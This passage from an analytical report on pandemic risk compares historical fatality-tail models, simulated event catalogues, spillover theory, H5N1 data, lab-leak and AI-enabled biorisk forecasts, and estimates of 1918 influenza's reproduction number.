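Cirillo and Taleb conclude that compartment models help to explain an epidemic's course, but that nobody should use the models' average outcomes to decide on precautions. The evidence for an infinite mean is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The standard error of their shape parameter is 0.52, so 1, the threshold for an infinite mean, lies only 1.2 standard errors below the estimate. They acknowledge that more data might make the mean finite. The parameter remained above 1 when they altered every toll by up to 20 percent and when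 they dropped up to seven epidemics at random, but neither test adds the epidemics that nobody recorded.

### Whether the data can settle the shape

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found the evidence inconclusive. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted all 72 well when truncated at 1,000 deaths. Its tail is heavy, but its mean is finite. A power law, the form that Cirillo and Taleb's tail approaches for very large tolls, fitted only the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths.

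Corral also generated artificial sets of 72 epidemics from the log-normal distribution and applied Cirillo and Taleb's checks to them. The artificial data looked the same as the real data. In particular, the largest event's share of the total did not shrink to zero, even though the log-normal distribution has a finite mean, so 72 events are too few for that check to work.

The power-law fit is also doubtful because its exponent depends on where the tail begins. An exponent below 1 means an infinite mean. Corral found an exponent of 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, 0.45 for those with more than about 360,000, and more than 1 for the highest thresholds. A true power law would give a roughly constant exponent, while a log-normal distribution gives one that rises with the threshold, as it does here. A power law fit the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but it also fit the largest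 events in the artificial log-normal data.

The record has obvious gaps. Between 735 and 1485 it contains only one epidemic, the Black Death. Corral lists ten missing epidemics in Spain alone, each of which killed more than 10,000 people. Restricting the data to 1485 to 2000 removes the Black Death and leaves 50 epidemics, but barely changes the fitted curves. The fit therefore doesn't seem to depend much on one medieval estimate, but the restricted list may be just as incomplete.

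The power law has some theoretical support. In a simple branching model, where each case infects a random number of others, outbreaks with an R below 1 stay small, while those with an R above 1 either die out early or grow without limit. Outbreak sizes follow a power law only when R is exactly 1. Corral points out that societies push R down towards 1 once deaths mount, and so may keep large epidemics near that value. The exponent would then be 0.5, which again implies an infinite mean. Corral thinks this argument makes a power law plausible but does not replace data.

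The choice between the power law and the log-normal matters more for larger events. Corral's fitted power law puts 4.6 percent of the epidemics at or above 58.5 million deaths, Cirillo and Taleb's figure for 1918, while the log-normal puts 2.3 percent at or above that level. For a billion deaths, the shares are 1.7 percent and 0.25 percent, a sevenfold difference. A planner concerned with another 1918 can accept a twofold difference, which is no larger than the uncertainty about the 1918 toll, but an estimate of the risk of something much worse relies on the chosen formula.

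### Where the tail must end

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the average toll can't really be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb allow for this with a transformation that stretches the scale near the world's population of 7.7 billion:

**Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]**

Here Y is the actual death toll, L the smallest toll considered and H the world population, 7.7 billion. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity, so Z can follow an unlimited Pareto curve while Y stays below H. They fit the curve to Z, then convert the result back to actual deaths to get what they call a shadow mean. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million, compared with an observed average of 13.9 million. For all epidemics on their list, it is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million.

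Corral accepts that death tolls have an upper limit but objects to how the tail approaches it. The transformation turns the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths into 138.7 million and changes every smaller toll by less. The data therefore contain no information about the curve's shape between 140 million and 7.7 billion deaths, so that shape is an assumption, and it largely determines the average.

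The average annual death toll implied by Marani and colleagues' curve depends on how large an epidemic is assumed to be possible. This calculation assumes 0.7 epidemics a year, a population of 8 billion and, for simplicity, that each epidemic lasts one year. The average is about 0.4 million deaths a year if no epidemic can kill more than 1 percent of humanity, about 0.8 million if the limit is 10 percent, and about 1.7 million if there is no limit short of extinction. Nobody has observed an epidemic that would help to choose between the last two assumptions.

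Corral illustrates the same point with COVID-19. When the pandemic had killed a million people, past epidemics that reached that toll had killed 21 million on average by the time they ended. The log-normal distribution gave an expected toll of 109 million, and the power law gave an infinite one. WHO's later estimate of 22 million happens to be close to the historical average, but a single outcome cannot show which expected value was right, because under both distributions most epidemics end far below the mean.

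### Estimates from simulated pandemics

Fan and colleagues estimated the average number of influenza deaths per year. They split pandemics into two groups, above and below 10 deaths per 10,000 people worldwide. For the less severe group, they relied on recent history and assumed two pandemics a century with an average of 2.5 deaths per 10,000. These pandemics contribute about 37,000 deaths a year at the 2015 world population.

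For more severe pandemics they relied on AIR's model, which led them to assume one every 63 years, killing an average of 58 in every 10,000 people, or about 43 million. These pandemics add an average of 680,000 deaths a year, which brings the total to about 720,000. They gave a range of 430,000 to 1 million because they judged 40 percent either way to be reasonable.

The estimate of one severe pandemic every 63 years is hard to reconcile with their historical table. At that rate, 300 years should have produced almost five, and a Poisson process would yield one or none only about 5 percent of the time. Air travel and larger cities may have raised the rate, but then the estimate depends on AIR's model and not on the historical record. COVID-19, with about 28 deaths per 10,000 people, would count as severe by their definition, though it was not influenza.

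In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used an *event catalogue*, a database of simulated outbreaks. Insurers use the same technique for earthquakes and hurricanes, where the historical record is also too short. The catalogue for respiratory diseases covers influenza and new coronaviruses and contains 100,000 simulated years, each a possible version of next year.

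The technical annexes to *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the volume that contains the chapter, describe the simulation. It first draws the time between pandemics. For influenza, these gaps follow a Weibull distribution with an average of about 30 years. The annual chance of a pandemic therefore rises from about 2 percent ten years after the last one to about 6 percent after forty, whereas a Poisson process would keep it constant. The simulation chooses where an outbreak starts using a risk map, which places about a third of influenza outbreaks in Asia and 18 percent in Africa.

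The simulation then assigns each virus its properties. R0 for influenza lies between 1 and 3, and almost half the draws fall between 1.9 and 2.1. The case fatality ratio comes from a heavy-tailed distribution that runs from 0.017 to 29 percent and varies with a country's preparedness. A compartment model simulates the infection's daily spread through thousands of local populations connected by commuters and air passengers. Closures and other measures begin after a delay, and a vaccine may follow. For influenza, the earliest vaccine arrives after 180 days.

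Scenarios with similar R0 values can produce very different numbers of infections and deaths. In one, a virus that emerges in Canada with an R0 of 1.68 and a fatality ratio of 1.74 percent infects 686 million people and kills 12.3 million. In another, a virus that emerges in Türkiye with an R0 of 1.72 and a fatality ratio of 4.54 percent infects 1.8 billion and kills 83.3 million. This is partly because control measures bring R to just under 1 in the Canadian scenario but leave it just above 1 in the Turkish one. In both, the measures reduce R by about 40 percent, far more than the 3 to 10 percent that the annexes list for pandemic influenza.

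Madhav and colleagues rank the 100,000 simulated years by deaths to obtain probabilities. The thousandth-worst year has 68 million deaths, so a toll at least that high has an annual probability of 1 percent. The table shows the probabilities for other death tolls.

| Annual probability | Return period | Deaths at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 5.6 million |
| 2% | 50 years | 35 million |
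| 1% | 100 years | 68 million |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 110 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 220 million |

Respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year across all simulated years, but very few years are close to that average. Half the simulated outbreaks kill about 120 people each, while the 1.4 percent of outbreaks with more than 50 million deaths account for 68 percent of all deaths.

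Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic with a toll like that of COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year, a return period of 33 to 50 years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 40 to 53 percent. They compared COVID-19's 6.5 million reported deaths with a version of the catalogue that they had adjusted for under-reporting. In the unadjusted catalogue, a toll as high as WHO's figure of 22 million has a similar return period of 35 years. The simulations and the historical curve of Marani and colleagues differ by a factor of two or three at most. Both contradict the common description of COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century event, though the historical curve only just does.

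### Why the estimates differ

Fan and colleagues estimated 720,000 deaths a year, while the catalogue of Madhav and colleagues gives 2.5 million. Half the difference is due to coronaviruses, which account for 890,000 of the deaths in the catalogue and which Fan and colleagues left out because they considered only influenza.

That leaves 1.6 million influenza deaths a year in Madhav and colleagues' estimate and 720,000 in Fan and colleagues'. The estimates differ in how deadly a typical influenza pandemic would be today, which depends on fatality ratios, treatment and the effect of control measures. The assumed frequencies are similar, since Fan and colleagues assume a pandemic every 28 years and the catalogue's gaps average about 30. Dividing the annual deaths by these frequencies gives about 48 million deaths per pandemic for Madhav and colleagues and about 20 million for Fan and colleagues.

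The annexes are not entirely clear about which inputs matter most. According to the text, the timing of control measures, the timing of vaccines and R0 all strongly influence the number of infections. But the printed coefficients, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), are 0.002 for the timing of control measures, 0.05 for vaccine timing (ignoring its sign) and 0.41 for R0. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy by running the model, because much of the code and data is proprietary.

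The two estimates are also not independent. Dean Jamison is an author of both, and Nita Madhav wrote the AIR report from which Fan and colleagues took their figures for a modern recurrence of the 1918 pandemic. An earlier estimate by Madhav and others used methods similar to AIR's and was below 720,000. The rise to 2.5 million therefore reflects changing assumptions and wider coverage within one line of research, and agreement between these studies would add little confidence.

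The tails differ as well. On the curve of Marani and colleagues, an epidemic ten times rarer is about 25 times as intense. On the hyperbolic curve of Fan and colleagues, it is between five and six times as deadly. In the catalogue, going from a return period of 100 years to one of 1,000 multiplies the toll by only 3.2. Simulated tolls are limited because the inputs cap R0 and the fatality ratio and because an epidemic runs out of people to infect, while a power law fitted to historical tolls has no such limits.

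The consequences are clearest for a pandemic that kills the same share of people as the 1918 pandemic did. The next table scales four possible 1918 death tolls from a population of 1.8 billion to the 2020 population of 7.8 billion, and gives the approximate return period for each on both curves.

| Deaths in 1918–1920 | Same share of 7.8 billion | Marani and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
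| 17 million | 74 million | 250 years | 110 years |
| 32 million | 139 million | 400 years | 300 years |
| 50 million | 217 million | 550 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 million | 433 million | 900 years | more than 1,000 years |

The two columns measure slightly different things, since the historical curve describes epidemics without modern medicine and the catalogue includes it. Even so, the choice of death toll affects the return period more than the choice of study does. Raising the toll from 17 to 50 million deaths roughly doubles the return period on one curve and multiplies it by nine on the other.

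Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues also placed the 1918 pandemic on their own curve, with a very different result. In the 2023 working-paper version of their study, its annual probability is below 0.001 percent, or less than once in 100,000 years, and its ten-year probability is below 1 percent. An annual probability of 0.001 percent would give only 0.01 percent over ten years, so the annual figure may be a misprint for 0.1 percent. For this comparison they used the catalogue of reported deaths, in which tolls are lower and an event of a given size is rarer. The 1918 tolls are historians' estimates, not counts of reported deaths, so the full catalogue is the better match. In that catalogue, a repeat of the 1918 death rate has an annual probability of between 0.1 and 1 percent for tolls of 17 to 50 million.

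## Whether the past rate of pandemics still holds

Calculating a return period from history means assuming that pandemics begin about as often now as they did in the past. Marani and colleagues rejected that assumption for epidemics in general. They estimated that the annual probability of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has varied about sevenfold since 1600, peaking at 1.9 percent.

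Influenza pandemics alone are too few to show whether their rate has changed. At the long-run rate of 14 in 510 years, about 3.5 should have begun since 1900, and four did (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009). That fits a constant rate, but even if the rate had doubled in 1900, the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been one in six. Researchers therefore also look at the emergence of new diseases from animals, which happens more often.

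### More emergence or better detection

Marani and colleagues cite research that found that the yearly rate of disease emergence rose significantly between 1940 and 2000. One plausible reason is that clearing forest for farms brings people and livestock closer to wild animals. Another is that large herds and flocks give a virus many hosts near people. Air travel gives a local outbreak more chances to spread, though it doesn't cause more viruses to infect people in the first place.

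Better detection probably explains part of the increase in recorded outbreaks. Cambeiro's *What Comes After COVID* lists 12 pandemics and smaller outbreaks of dangerous new pathogens between 1900 and 2022. The smaller outbreaks cluster in recent decades, which Cambeiro attributes mainly to poor surveillance earlier in the period. Older records have the same weakness. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* found 5,338 records of epidemics in a Chinese compendium, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty, and warns that better documentation may explain part of the increase after 1400.

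Large epidemics are harder to miss, and they were about four times as common around 1918 as from 2000 to 2019, according to figures from Marani and colleagues. Both trends could be real if more new diseases are appearing while sanitation, vaccines and containment stop more of them from becoming epidemics. A count of new diseases would then exaggerate the change in pandemic risk.

Marani and colleagues calculated that if the rate of emergence tripled, the return period for an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 would fall from about 400 years to 127, with a confidence interval of 115 to 141. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 might have been without control measures, the chance of at least one in a century would rise from 38 to 76 percent.

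They consider a tripling of the rate of emergence consistent with recent changes. But the rise they cite ended in 2000, and their present-day estimate uses epidemics from 2000 to 2019, so it should already reflect that rise. The return period would fall to 127 years only if the rate tripled again from its current level. The calculation also assumes that additional outbreaks would be as likely to become severe as earlier ones.

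### Frequent spillover and rare host jumps

A *spillover* is an infection that passes from one host species to another. A *host jump* happens when the pathogen then keeps spreading in the new species. Most spillovers do not lead to host jumps. Rabies infects tens of thousands of people a year without spreading among them, while HIV has jumped to humans at least twice, presumably after far fewer spillovers.

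Simony and Kennedy (2026), in *Pathogen host jump risk is not predicted by spillover rate*, asked whether pathogens that spill over often are more likely to make the jump. If each spillover has a chance φ of leading to a host jump and there are λ spillovers a year, the chance of no jump in T years is:

**P(no host jump) = e^(−φλT)**

Nobody knows φ, but past failures provide evidence about it. A pathogen that has infected people a million times without establishing itself must have a very low φ. A high spillover rate therefore means more future chances but also more past failures. At high rates the two effects cancel, and the chance of a future jump approaches:

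**P(host jump) = 1 − 1 / (1 + c × F / P)^a**

P is the number of years in which the pathogen has spilled over without a jump, F is the number of years ahead, and c is the future spillover rate divided by the past rate. The exponent a reflects initial beliefs about φ. The spillover rate itself, λ, no longer appears.

If a is 0.1, as in Simony and Kennedy's examples, and c is 1, a pathogen that has been spilling over for one year has a 16 percent chance of a host jump in the next five years. The chance falls to 4 percent after ten years of spillover and 1 percent after fifty. These figures show how strongly risk depends on novelty, but they are not forecasts for any real pathogen. At lower spillover rates, the most dangerous pathogens may be those that spill over rarely, often or at an intermediate rate, depending on the initial beliefs.

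This result compares different pathogens, so the overall rate could still be rising. If spillovers of the fifty-year-old pathogen tripled, its five-year risk would rise from about 1 to 2.6 percent. Simony and Kennedy agree that reducing future spillover lowers the risk. But their model suggests that more infections with familiar viruses are less worrying than contact with new ones, so a modeller who counts all spillovers equally could misjudge the trend.

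The model assumes that spillovers are independent and that the average φ stays constant. But real viruses evolve, and people's immunity and living conditions change. Simony and Kennedy say the current version is unsuitable for predicting how real pathogens behave.

### H5N1 as a current example

H5N1 bird flu shows how hard it is to decide whether a pathogen is new. Yuksel and Mideo (2026), in *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is*, compare the lineage found in live bird markets in 2017 with a related one now causing large outbreaks in wild birds, poultry and mammals. The older lineage's failure to establish itself in people is reassuring if the two count as one pathogen, but it is weak evidence about the newer one if they count as separate pathogens. Yuksel and Mideo doubt that evolution makes past failures completely irrelevant, but the model can't determine how much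 weight to give them.

Countries have reported roughly 1,000 human H5N1 infections to WHO since 2003, and nearly half of those patients died. Recent US cases have been much milder. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) counts 76 US cases of H5 bird flu from April 2024 to 27 November 2026, in an update reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Of these patients, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle, 24 to poultry farms or culling, and three to other animals. The other three had no known exposure.

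CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) describes most US cases as mild and reports three deaths, all in people at higher risk because of their age or health conditions. The latest person to die was a dairy worker in Washington State, on 1 November 2026. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) calls this the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings.

CDC has found no spread between people in the United States. WHO, ECDC and CDC all rate the risk to the general population as low. For people exposed to infected animals, WHO and ECDC rate it low to moderate, while CDC rates it moderate to high.

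Three deaths among 76 cases give a case fatality ratio of 4 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 11 percent. Chance can't explain the gap between this and the worldwide ratio, but differences in detection may explain part of it. Hospitals are more likely to test severely ill patients, while US authorities also look for mild illness among exposed workers. If nine milder infections went unrecorded for every case reported worldwide, the worldwide ratio would be about 5 percent. Differences in lineage, exposure and treatment may also contribute.

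Neither ratio predicts how deadly a pandemic strain would be. The virus would have to change to spread easily between people, and the changed strain could be milder or more severe. It would also reach many more children, older people and people with chronic illnesses than the farm outbreaks have.

The lack of sustained spread is only weak evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 independent infections led to a host jump, the 95 percent upper limit on φ, the chance that an infection leads to one, is about 0.3 percent. The United States has reported about 28 cases a year, so at that limit the chance of a host jump from US cases would be up to about 8 percent a year, though the true figure could be close to zero. Undetected infections do not change this estimate if the detection rate stays constant, because ten times as many infections would make the upper limit on φ ten times lower, leaving the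 yearly chance about the same.

### Laboratory accidents and deliberate release

A laboratory could not have released human influenza in 1918, because researchers did not isolate the virus until 1933. Most of the historical record therefore predates the risk of a laboratory release. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, calls a laboratory origin for COVID-19 "plausible, though unproven". Cambeiro counts two pandemics since 1900 that killed more than 20 million people within three years, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. A laboratory accident caused at most one of them, which is too few to estimate a rate.

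Smaller accidents occur, but few lead to epidemics. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, October 2026) discusses the death of a technician at a Siberian laboratory, reportedly from plague. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that estimates global risks, put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the following year at 0.7 percent.

In *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025) modelled where infections would spread after a laboratory leak or a natural emergence. Their compartment model connects 195 countries through travel data. Each run starts with 1,000 infected people in one country, uses transmission rates estimated for COVID-19 and covers 30 days.

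They then weighted the runs by each country's relative chance of being the origin. For natural emergence, they used an index of vulnerability to infectious disease. For leaks, they combined the floor area of high-containment laboratories with a score for biosafety rules.

Natural outbreaks were concentrated in Central Africa on day 10, but by day 30 the United States, India and China had the most infections. In outbreaks caused by leaks, the United States and India already had the most infections on day 10. Leaks starting in India accounted for 30 percent of worldwide infections on day 30, those in the United States for 11 percent and those in China for 6 percent. Because many high-containment laboratories are in well-connected countries, a leak could leave other countries less time to respond.

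These are relative risks, so the model can't show how often leaks happen or whether they are more likely than natural pandemics. The biosafety scores record whether a country has rules, not whether laboratories follow them. Tieman and colleagues also filled in missing floor areas with an average. When they simulated a faster-spreading disease, the ranking changed considerably, although 24 of the top 30 countries stayed in the top 30.

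Tieman and colleagues did not model deliberate release. They cite the Rhodesian government in the late 1970s and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s as evidence that some people have the intent and ability to do this. Neither caused a pandemic, so again there is no historical rate to extrapolate from.

Cambeiro's forecast shows how much judgement it takes to adjust the past rate for present conditions. Cambeiro started with a 16 percent chance, based on events since 1900, that a new pandemic would begin between 2023 and 2032 and kill more than 20 million people. To account for better health, medicine and disease control, Cambeiro lowered the estimate to 7.5 percent, then raised it to 12 percent for laboratory leaks, 16 percent for wider access to biotechnology, and 19 percent for air travel and contact with animals.

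The final figure is close to the historical one only because two large adjustments nearly cancel. The adjustment for leaks may also count some of the risk twice, since the starting rate already includes COVID-19, which may have come from a laboratory.

### Forecasts of AI and human-caused epidemics

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could help people do laboratory work they otherwise could not do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

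The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

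The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to produce an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attacks by individuals. Using historical cases and expert judgement, it estimates that substantial AI help could raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

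Forecasters could check one of their assumptions against a laboratory trial in which the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks. Among those with access to LLMs, 5.2 percent completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median predictions were 27 percent with LLMs and 12 percent without. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The question about 2028 also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and explicitly included accidents.

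The forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test but overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about the more capable ones available now. If a later trial found that LLMs raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, the median forecast would be 0.7 percent.

Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. A forecast of 0.3 percent a year is almost impossible to check, because most years would pass without an epidemic whether the true chance was 0.03 or 3 percent.

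*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticised research in this area as often speculative and limited in its methods. Evidence from actual use is also hard to interpret. Tabarrok cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic, an AI company, on five cases in which researchers turned to its models for work that might help someone develop a biological weapon. The researchers' intentions and the share of such cases that the company detects are unknown.

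These forecasts also concern much smaller events than the 1918 pandemic. If human-caused epidemics followed the severity curve of Marani and colleagues, about 1.7 percent of those with more than 100,000 deaths in a year would be at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic. If the annual risk of an epidemic above that threshold were 1.5 percent, one as intense as 1918 would occur on average once in almost 4,000 years. But there is no evidence that human-caused epidemics would follow this curve. If one in ten reached the intensity of 1918, they would raise the annual risk of such a pandemic from the historical 0.25 percent to 0.4 percent, or from once in 400 years to once in 250.

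## Measuring how fast influenza spread in 1918

To estimate how fast a pandemic would spread, modellers need the reproduction number, R, and many base it on the 1918 pandemic. Nobody recorded who infected whom, so researchers infer R from how quickly deaths rose in the first weeks of an epidemic.

### From deaths to R

Researchers first measure the daily growth rate, r, of excess deaths. If r is 0.2, deaths rise by about 22 percent a day and double every three and a half days.

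Most victims died a week or more after infection, but this delay does not stop deaths from growing at the same rate as infections. If infections double every three and a half days and a constant share of them end in death, deaths also double every three and a half days, only later. *Quantifying the transmission potential of pandemic influenza* (Chowell and Nishiura, 2007) shows that this holds for any pattern of delays that stays the same over time. Researchers therefore need the delay only to work out when the infections occurred.

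The next step is to convert growth into R. Suppose people carry the virus for an average of L days before they become infectious (the latent period) and then stay infectious for an average of D days. If they leave each stage at a constant rate, then:

**R = (1 + rL)(1 + rD)**

The longer each round of infection takes, the more people each patient must infect to produce the same daily growth. With a daily growth rate (r) of 0.2, a latent period of 1.9 days and an infectious period of 4.1 days, R is 1.38 × 1.82, or about 2.5. If both periods last 1.5 days, R is 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7. Both estimates use the same death records and differ only in the assumed generation interval, which is six days in the first and three in the second.

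The estimate of R also depends on how much the interval between infections varies. If every new infection came exactly six days after the infection that caused it, the same growth would imply an R of 3.3. When intervals vary, the shorter ones speed up the epidemic, so a lower R is enough to produce that growth.

The calculation also assumes that the fatality ratio stays constant. If it doubled over three weeks because nurses and doctors fell ill, deaths would grow at a rate of 0.233 a day while infections grew at 0.2. A researcher who assumed the six-day interval would then calculate an R of 2.8 instead of 2.5.

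### What the estimates show

Mills and colleagues applied this approach to their 45 US cities, using the six-day interval from the first example. The median R was 2 when they used the first three weeks of clear excess deaths in each city, and half the cities fell between 1.7 and 2.3. When they used the two weeks of fastest growth instead, the median was 2.7.

Chowell and Nishiura collected estimates for the autumn wave from other studies. The table gives a selection.

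| Place | Assumed interval (days) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 45 US cities | 6 | 2.7 |
| The same 45 cities | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| San Francisco, early growth only | 6 | 2.4 |
| San Francisco, whole epidemic | 6 | 3.5 |
| Geneva | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Scandinavian cities | 6 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 83 UK cities | 2.6 or 3.2 | 1.7–2.0 |
| Military camp in New Zealand | 0.9 to 1.6 | 1.3–3.1 |

The two rows for the 45 cities show how much of the variation in R comes from the assumed interval. Chowell and Nishiura note that recent influenza studies suggest shorter intervals than researchers used to assume, which favours the lower R values. But nobody measured the interval in 1918, and the modern figures come from other strains. An R of about 2, with a range from 1.5 to 3, is a fair summary for cities. Modellers should use each R with the interval that produced it. If a model combines the R of 2.7, which was calculated with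 a six-day interval, with a three-day interval, its epidemic will grow much faster than the real one did.

The estimate of R also depends on which weeks are used. Yang, Petkova and Shaman (2013), in *The 1918 influenza pandemic in New York City*, used daily deaths and a simpler model with no latent period. Assuming people were infectious for two days, they estimated R in the autumn wave at 1.74 over the first week, 1.52 over the first two weeks and 1.43 over the first three. Assuming four days instead raised the first-week estimate to about 2.4.

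The statistical method alone can change the estimated reproduction number (R). Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, used two methods to fit the same compartment model to daily reported cases, not deaths, from San Francisco's autumn wave. Least squares picks the parameter values that bring the model's curve closest to the data, while Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior range of plausible values. With 30 days of data, ending just before the peak, the Bayesian estimates imply an R of about 1.7 and the least-squares estimates an R of 1.35.

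The two methods differed far more on the share of infections that doctors had reported, which was 3 percent in the Bayesian fit and 100 percent in the least-squares fit. Estimates of deaths per infection based on these fits would therefore differ about thirtyfold. The least-squares figure was also unstable, since it had been 1 percent five days earlier. Before an epidemic peaks, a small outbreak with full reporting and a huge one with hardly any can produce similar case counts.

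The Bayesian fit forecast the next 30 days much better, with an average error of about 490 cases a day, compared with 7,400 for the other fit. This does not prove that doctors missed 97 percent of infections, because the model keeps contact rates constant, so cases can peak only as susceptible people run out. San Franciscans may also have reduced their contacts. Both fits also imply a generation interval of only about a day and a half, and a longer interval would have given a higher R for the same growth.

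### Why these are effective values

All these figures are estimates of the effective R, even where researchers label them R0. If some people were already immune, R0 was higher than the effective R. Mills and colleagues assumed that at least 70 percent of Americans were susceptible in September 1918, so dividing their two medians by 0.7 gives upper limits for R0 of 2.9 and 3.9.

Crowding probably raised R in barracks and hospitals. Chowell and Nishiura cite a report that 78 percent of the nurses at the San Francisco Hospital caught influenza. The evidence is weaker for whole cities. Mills and colleagues found no significant link between population density and R in the first three weeks, and only a modest one in the weeks of fastest growth.

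Troop movements could also make the estimates of R too high, because trains that kept bringing infected soldiers into a city would make deaths there rise faster than local transmission alone would. Changes in behaviour lower the estimates. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in New York's R after the first week partly to public awareness and bans on gatherings, though the virus may also have been running out of susceptible people in the neighbourhoods it reached first.

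### Why the pandemic came in waves

The simplest compartment model produces a single wave, but England had three within nine months, and New York had four between February 1918 and April 1920. Any explanation has to account for why the early waves stopped while enough people were still susceptible for a larger wave to follow.

Season is one possible explanation, because influenza usually spreads less in summer. This explains the English summer wave better than the first wave in New York, which began in late winter. Yang and colleagues found that humidity in New York was low then, which should have helped the virus spread. Yet that wave killed about 3,800 people, compared with almost 22,000 in the autumn.

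Changes in behaviour could also end a wave early and allow another once people relaxed. A model by He and colleagues that combined these changes with school terms and the weather reproduced the deaths in England and Wales, with a median R0 of 2.36. Bolton, McCaw and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of changing host immunity on 1918–19 pandemic dynamics*, object that such a model cannot explain why some people fell ill in more than one wave.

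The evidence comes from household surveys of about 16,000 people in Blackburn, Leicester, Manchester, Newcastle and Wigan. Of every 1,000 people, about 238 reported an illness, and 17 of those had been ill in at least two waves. If illness in the summer had made no difference to the risk in the autumn, about 8.7 per 1,000 would have been ill in both seasons. The actual figure was 6.1, which suggests that summer illness gave some protection, though far from complete. Some of the repeat illnesses may have been other infections, and untrained staff collected many of the reports.

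Viral change would explain both the repeat illnesses and the greater severity of the autumn wave. The surviving samples suggest that at least two lineages were circulating, but there are too few to show whether a new variant caused each wave. Alternatively, people may have lost protection they had at the start. Yang and colleagues suggest that the seasonal influenza of early 1918 gave New Yorkers protection against the pandemic virus, and that this protection faded by the autumn.

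Bolton and colleagues tested combinations of these ideas by fitting eight versions of a compartment model to weekly deaths and symptom reports from the five cities. Two versions predicted a fourth wave that did not occur. Three others fit the data only if at least 88 percent of people had protection beforehand, which the team considered implausible.

In the best-fitting of the three remaining versions, about 40 percent of people were protected at first. Three quarters of that protection disappeared rapidly during the first wave, perhaps because the virus changed enough to evade it. Infection then gave about three months of protection. The other two versions did not need this early loss, but they had immunity lasting only about ten days after a first infection, and people needed up to three infections to gain lasting protection. That is hard to believe unless several distinct viruses were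 circulating.

The fit does not prove that early protection was lost. The preferred version has 19 adjustable parameters, omits closures and other distancing, and uses no data on age. It also requires transmission to be 50 to 100 percent higher in winter, which Bolton and colleagues consider too large an effect for climate alone, so the seasonal term may reflect school holidays or changes in behaviour. The repeat illnesses are unlikely to be explained by behaviour alone, but the records can't distinguish viral change from fading immunity.

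As a further explanation, Yang and colleagues suggest that each wave in New York may have begun in communities that earlier waves had missed. R in the first week was similar in all four waves, at 1.74, 1.74, 1.66 and 1.86. If immunity had built up evenly across the city, later waves should have started more slowly.

The estimate of R0 depends heavily on the choice of explanation. In the version of the model that Bolton and colleagues prefer, R0 is roughly 5 to 6, more than twice the value that He and colleagues found, because the model includes many more unnoticed infections and much more immunity. Yet its effective R in the second and third waves peaks at only 1.2 to 1.5. A modeller who used an R0 of 5 without the accompanying immunity would predict an epidemic that spread much faster than the one in 1918.

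### What still applies today

For a virus with the same biology as the 1918 strain, the 1918 values for the chance of infection per contact and the infectious period are more likely to apply today than the contact patterns of 1918, because households, schools and workplaces have changed.

Households in most rich countries are smaller than in 1918. Suppose an infected person has a 20 percent chance of infecting each person at home and infects 1.2 people elsewhere. R would be 2.0 if households had five people on average, but 1.5 if they had 2.5. The generation interval may also change, because Chowell and Nishiura expect infections between close contacts to happen sooner than those between casual ones.

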